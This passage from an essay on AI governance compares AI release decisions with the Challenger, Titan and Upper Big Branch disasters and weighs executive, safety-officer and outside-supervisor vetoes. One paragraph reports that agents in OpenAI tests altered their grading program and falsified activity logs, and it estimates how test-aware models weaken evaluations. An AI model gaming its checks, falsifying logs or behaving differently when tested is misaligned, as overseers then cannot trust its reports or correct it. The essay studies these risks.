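These criticisms apply less to a comparison of how managers treat objections, because that comparison doesn't require AI to fail the way a rubber ring does. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is so new that it needs its own theory of safety. They and Pike (2025) also reject the focus on hypothetical future catastrophes. Pike writes that AI has not yet had a disaster on the scale of Challenger and wants existing safety standards in medicine and aviation applied to it first. Still, at least six differences affect who should have the last word.

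There is no agreed way to measure the danger of AI. Thiokol's engineers could squeeze an O-ring between metal plates and time how long it took to spring back, but AI developers have no equivalent theory of how their systems fail. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they do not apply consistent criteria for accepting a risk. It describes safety cases for AI as still at an early stage and leaves open whether they suit a technology that changes so fast. In October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the New York City Council how big the risk was (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*).

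An engineer's veto makes most sense when the engineer knows the answer, and an AI safety officer may have little more than an informed opinion. This is a serious argument for giving the chief executive the last word, but the executive doesn't know the answer either. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal for "affirmative safety", under which developers would have to show that certain risks are below a preset limit. If nobody can yet measure the risk, a strict version of that rule would block every advanced model, so the rule has to accept rougher evidence where the possible harm is smaller.

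An AI model, unlike a rubber ring, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. During OpenAI's tests in 2026, agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models and passes all the safe ones. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. If dangerous models recognise the test 70% of the time and behave well whenever they do, the test catches only 27% of them, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 7.5%. Both the safety officer and the chief executive would then be relying on weaker evidence than they thought.

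An AI company can put people at risk without their agreement. Titan's passengers chose to board and Massey's miners chose to work underground, though neither group knew all the dangers. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and in the worst cases that AI companies themselves describe, everyone would be at risk. This is an argument for a check outside the company, because a safety officer is also an employee and cannot consent on the public's behalf.

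A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, whereas no one could call Challenger back after lift-off. That makes a mistaken release less harmful and is a reason to allow some releases on weaker evidence. The reason doesn't apply if the company publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, because others can then copy the model and it is "beyond anyone's power to withdraw", according to Just Security. Being able to withdraw a product also helps little if nobody does it in time. Boeing and the FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX at any point in the five months between its crashes. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, so a check made only before release would have come too late.

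If one AI company slows down, its rivals may go ahead anyway. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes staff who wrote that every AI company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Some rivals also dispute the danger. Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears "made up" and that Chinese officials called them "fearmongering".

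If one AI company withholds a model while its rival releases one, the benefit depends on how the two models' risks combine. Suppose each model has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. If one company holds back, the total chance falls from about 4% to 2%. But if both models would give the same attackers the same new ability, the rival's release creates most of the danger by itself, so holding back achieves little. A chief executive may understand this better than a safety officer, but also has the most to gain from concluding that holding back is pointless.

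The forum post about Apollo offers a counterexample to the claim that pausing means losing a race. In 1967 NASA halted crewed Apollo flights for twenty months after a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad, yet it still beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. An AI company, however, would have to pause on a warning, before anyone had died.

Rush told people that Titan was safe. In September 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for a slowdown in AI development. Altman agreed and postponed OpenAI's share sale to 2027, citing safety (WYSO, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). Chief executives who warn of catastrophe are probably more willing to listen to a safety objection than Rush was.

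Executives' warnings about AI may also help them win political influence and appeal to investors, according to experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). We can't predict from even a sincere warning what an executive will do when a rival is about to release a better model. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that people in AI are far more aware of the risks than NASA or Boeing were, but argue that awareness is not enough unless the organisation changes too. An executive who has warned of catastrophe would find it harder to claim after a disaster that he had thought the risk negligible.

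### Three designs tested against the cases

Suppose each organisation had used one of three arrangements. The table shows what would probably have changed.

| Who decides | Challenger | Titan | Upper Big Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive alone | Perhaps no launch, if someone had passed on the engineers' objection | No change | Little change |
| The chief executive, but a board or outside body can stop him | Perhaps no launch, if that body had heard of the dispute overnight | No dives without approval, if the law had required it | Some change, if the regulator had used its strongest powers |
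| The chief executive, with a safety officer's consent | Depends on who the officer was | No 2019 trip, as happened; no 2023 dives if an empty post counted as a refusal | Some change, if mining had needed continuing consent |

In the Challenger case, the answer depends on which organization's head would have decided. The head of Thiokol would have had the same reason as his managers to please NASA, an important customer. The head of NASA had no contract to lose by accepting a delay, but he might have trusted Thiokol's final recommendation to launch, as NASA's managers at Marshall did.

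Requiring a safety officer's consent would not have guaranteed a different result either. McDonald would have used a veto to stop the launch, but Lund, also an engineer, gave in to his superior. A veto works only if its holder can refuse superiors and customers without risking his career.

OceanGate's chief executive decided alone on safety. The board had the formal power to stop him but didn't use it, so a board's right to intervene is not enough if its members rely on the chief executive for information. An outside body would have been a stronger check, but only if the law had required its approval wherever Titan sailed.

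The director of engineering's refusal had already stopped the 2019 expedition. The post was empty in 2023, so a rule against diving without the director's signature would have stopped that season's dives too, unless Rush had ignored it or appointed someone more willing to sign.

Disasters like Upper Big Branch are harder to prevent because there was no single decision for a safety officer to approve. An annual sign-off would have changed nothing. The officer would have needed the power to stop mining whenever the airflow was too weak or the coal dust too thick, and protection for the foremen who reported these hazards. The federal regulator could already order miners out, but managers hid hazards from it and it held back its toughest sanctions. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similar failure in Swiss banking, where the regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years but did not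 use its strongest power until the bank collapsed in 2023.

AI development resembles the mine in this respect, since models can do harm while a company is training or testing them. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore let an outside supervisor stop training runs above a stated size, releases of models above a stated level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive and would be paid from a fund that all participating companies contribute to. To limit mistaken stops, they propose a short emergency halt that only an independent body could extend, with a quick right of appeal.

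They would begin with a contract, which a company could leave just when the supervisor wanted to stop something valuable. They acknowledge this and say lasting oversight needs a law. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide halt, goes further and argues that expertise in building AI gives companies no claim to "veto power over any of the efforts to shut their own work down". One can accept that argument without supporting a halt, because a check that needs the chief executive's agreement would not have stopped Rush.

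A safety officer inside the company would see problems sooner than an outside supervisor, who would depend on what the company reveals, but the officer would be easier to remove. If the chief executive needed the supervisor's consent to dismiss the officer, he could no longer get past an objection by firing the person who made it, as Rush did. The supervisor would also learn of the dispute when the chief executive tried to dismiss the officer.
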